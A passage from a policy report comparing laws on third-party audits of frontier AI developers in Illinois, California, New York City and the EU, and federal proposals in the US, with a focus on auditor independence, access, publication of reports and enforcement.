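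The Act does not define "financial interest". The term can't include the audit fee, which the Act allows, and it surely includes shares. It is less clear whether it includes a large consulting contract, so Accenture may or may not be able to audit Anthropic under the Act. The Act also sets no limit on how many years an auditor may serve, and a developer can replace an auditor whose report it disliked.

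The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's safety rules, the most important of which requires it to write and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer therefore largely sets the standard it is audited against. It would break its framework by skipping a strict test it had promised, but not by promising weak tests and carrying them out. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and can describe problems that a verdict on compliance would miss. Even so, a favourable Illinois audit does not establish that a model is safe.

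The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. But the developer may ban note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read everything on site. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they would make it hard for a second team to check the auditor's work. The Act also protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to the auditor. This gap is significant given the dismissals at OpenAI.

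The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself and must explain the reasons for them as far as possible. The Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive a redacted copy, so they may learn no more than the public does. The law is weaker in this respect than the EU's rules for platforms.

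A developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the Act, and the attorney general could use an unfavourable audit report as evidence. The report doesn't lead to a fine by itself, and the developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who gives a false pass and does not require anyone to recheck the auditor's work.

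### California's rules for AI auditors

Two California laws from September 2026 regulate AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to have an audit, which is almost the reverse of Illinois's approach.

Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must join a public registry from 1 January 2029. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bans auditors from reviewing their own work or having an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such an interest. People who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the audited party must wait 12 months before auditing it.

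The law also bars the people doing an audit from seeking or negotiating a job with the audited party during the audit. An earlier draft banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final version dropped this ban, so they can apply as soon as the audit ends.

AB 1405 requires auditors to describe any important gaps in their evidence or access. This would help readers judge a favourable report, but the auditor has to give the report only to the audited party, and this law does not require that party to publish it. The state can remove an auditor from the registry for breaking the rules. Licensed accountants can meet the independence requirements by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

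The other law, SB 813, requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these auditors may accept payment at market rates from the party they assess, as long as it does not depend on the result. They must not depend on that party for their operations or management. Every year, they must report to the state any changes in their funding that affect their independence.

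Future laws may make more use of these auditors. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the California laws were a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Virginia has asked a state commission to recommend how to license auditors, and its legislators could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on the Illinois and California bills.

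### Which rules let the audited party choose and pay

| Rule | Appointment | Payment | Access | Method | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employer or software vendor | Employer or vendor | Data from the employer or vendor | City's formulas | Employer posts a summary |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Platform | Platform; fee can't depend on the result | Relevant data and premises | Auditor, under EU rules | Platform publishes a redacted report; regulators get all of it |
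| EU, code of practice for AI | Developer | No outside source of funds | Enough to test the model | Evaluator and developer | AI Office gets the report; the public may get a summary |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer | Developer; fee can't depend on the result | Materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Auditor, largely against the developer's own framework | Developer publishes a redacted report |
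| California, AB 1405 and SB 813 | Audited party | Audited party may pay; under SB 813, the fee can't depend on the result | No right of access, but AB 1405 auditors must report gaps | Auditor, using recognised standards | AB 1405 report goes to the audited party |

Every rule in the table lets the audited party choose and pay its auditor, so even an auditor on a flat fee can lose next year's contract. The Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random and routinely back-checked their findings, but none of these rules requires either. A commissioner who wants those safeguards must put them in the contract.

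### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would place outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies in the United States. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsor the bill, and OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The bill was still a proposal in late November 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters would have to reintroduce it. The questions Broadband Breakfast lists for the next Congress include who will license and pay auditors.

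If Congress passes a law requiring equally strict audits, Illinois could let developers comply with the federal law instead of its own. Developers would then avoid paying for two similar audits a year.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check that the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to oversee the findings and the company's response.

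The accord does not settle who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not say who is qualified to do the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by hiring either a demanding evaluator or the firm that designed its controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and could gain business from the minimum qualifications she recommends, but her criticism is fair. Until somebody defines the terms, readers can learn very little about a company's auditor from its statement that it has met the accord.

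### Objections to mandatory audits

Some critics say too few people can do these audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. Similarly, a California Chamber of Commerce representative called an earlier draft of AB 1405 "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a registry without such standards would create distrust, according to Citizen Portal.

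Auditors are in short supply, but Illinois's law applies only to the largest developers and gives them until 2028 to find one. Much of the audit will involve checking documents and internal controls, which accounting and security firms already know how to do, and they can hire specialists for the rest. The shortage also makes it harder to replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. However, California's registry may not open until a year after Illinois's audits begin.

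The industry could also end up controlling its auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, co-wrote a September 2026 paper that warned of this and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies from new competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois law. California's SB 813 requires the working groups on auditor standards to include engineers from competing AI companies.

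Companies may support a law because it is reasonable, and their engineers know things about testing that legislators don't. SB 813 requires AI safety experts in the working groups and leaves the final criteria to the state. Illinois's revenue threshold spares small developers the cost of an audit. But if the industry persuades California to accept weak criteria, a place on the official list will mean little. Letting the state assign auditors would be better protection than excluding engineers from the discussion.

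Bogen also argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast. This is a serious problem for Local Law 144, which requires no action after a bad result, and for Illinois, where a developer can ignore the auditor's advice. An audit can still be useful as evidence. Under SB 813, a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can consider an audit but does not have to accept its conclusion. An earlier version of the bill would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A lenient certificate would then have been extremely valuable to a developer.

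The EU's rules for platforms come closest to answering Bogen's objection, because the platform must respond to each recommendation and a regulator that has the full report can impose a large fine. Illinois could move in this direction by giving its attorney general the unredacted report and requiring developers to fix serious faults by a set date. The state would also need staff to follow up on the reports, since New York City could impose daily fines on employers but rarely did.
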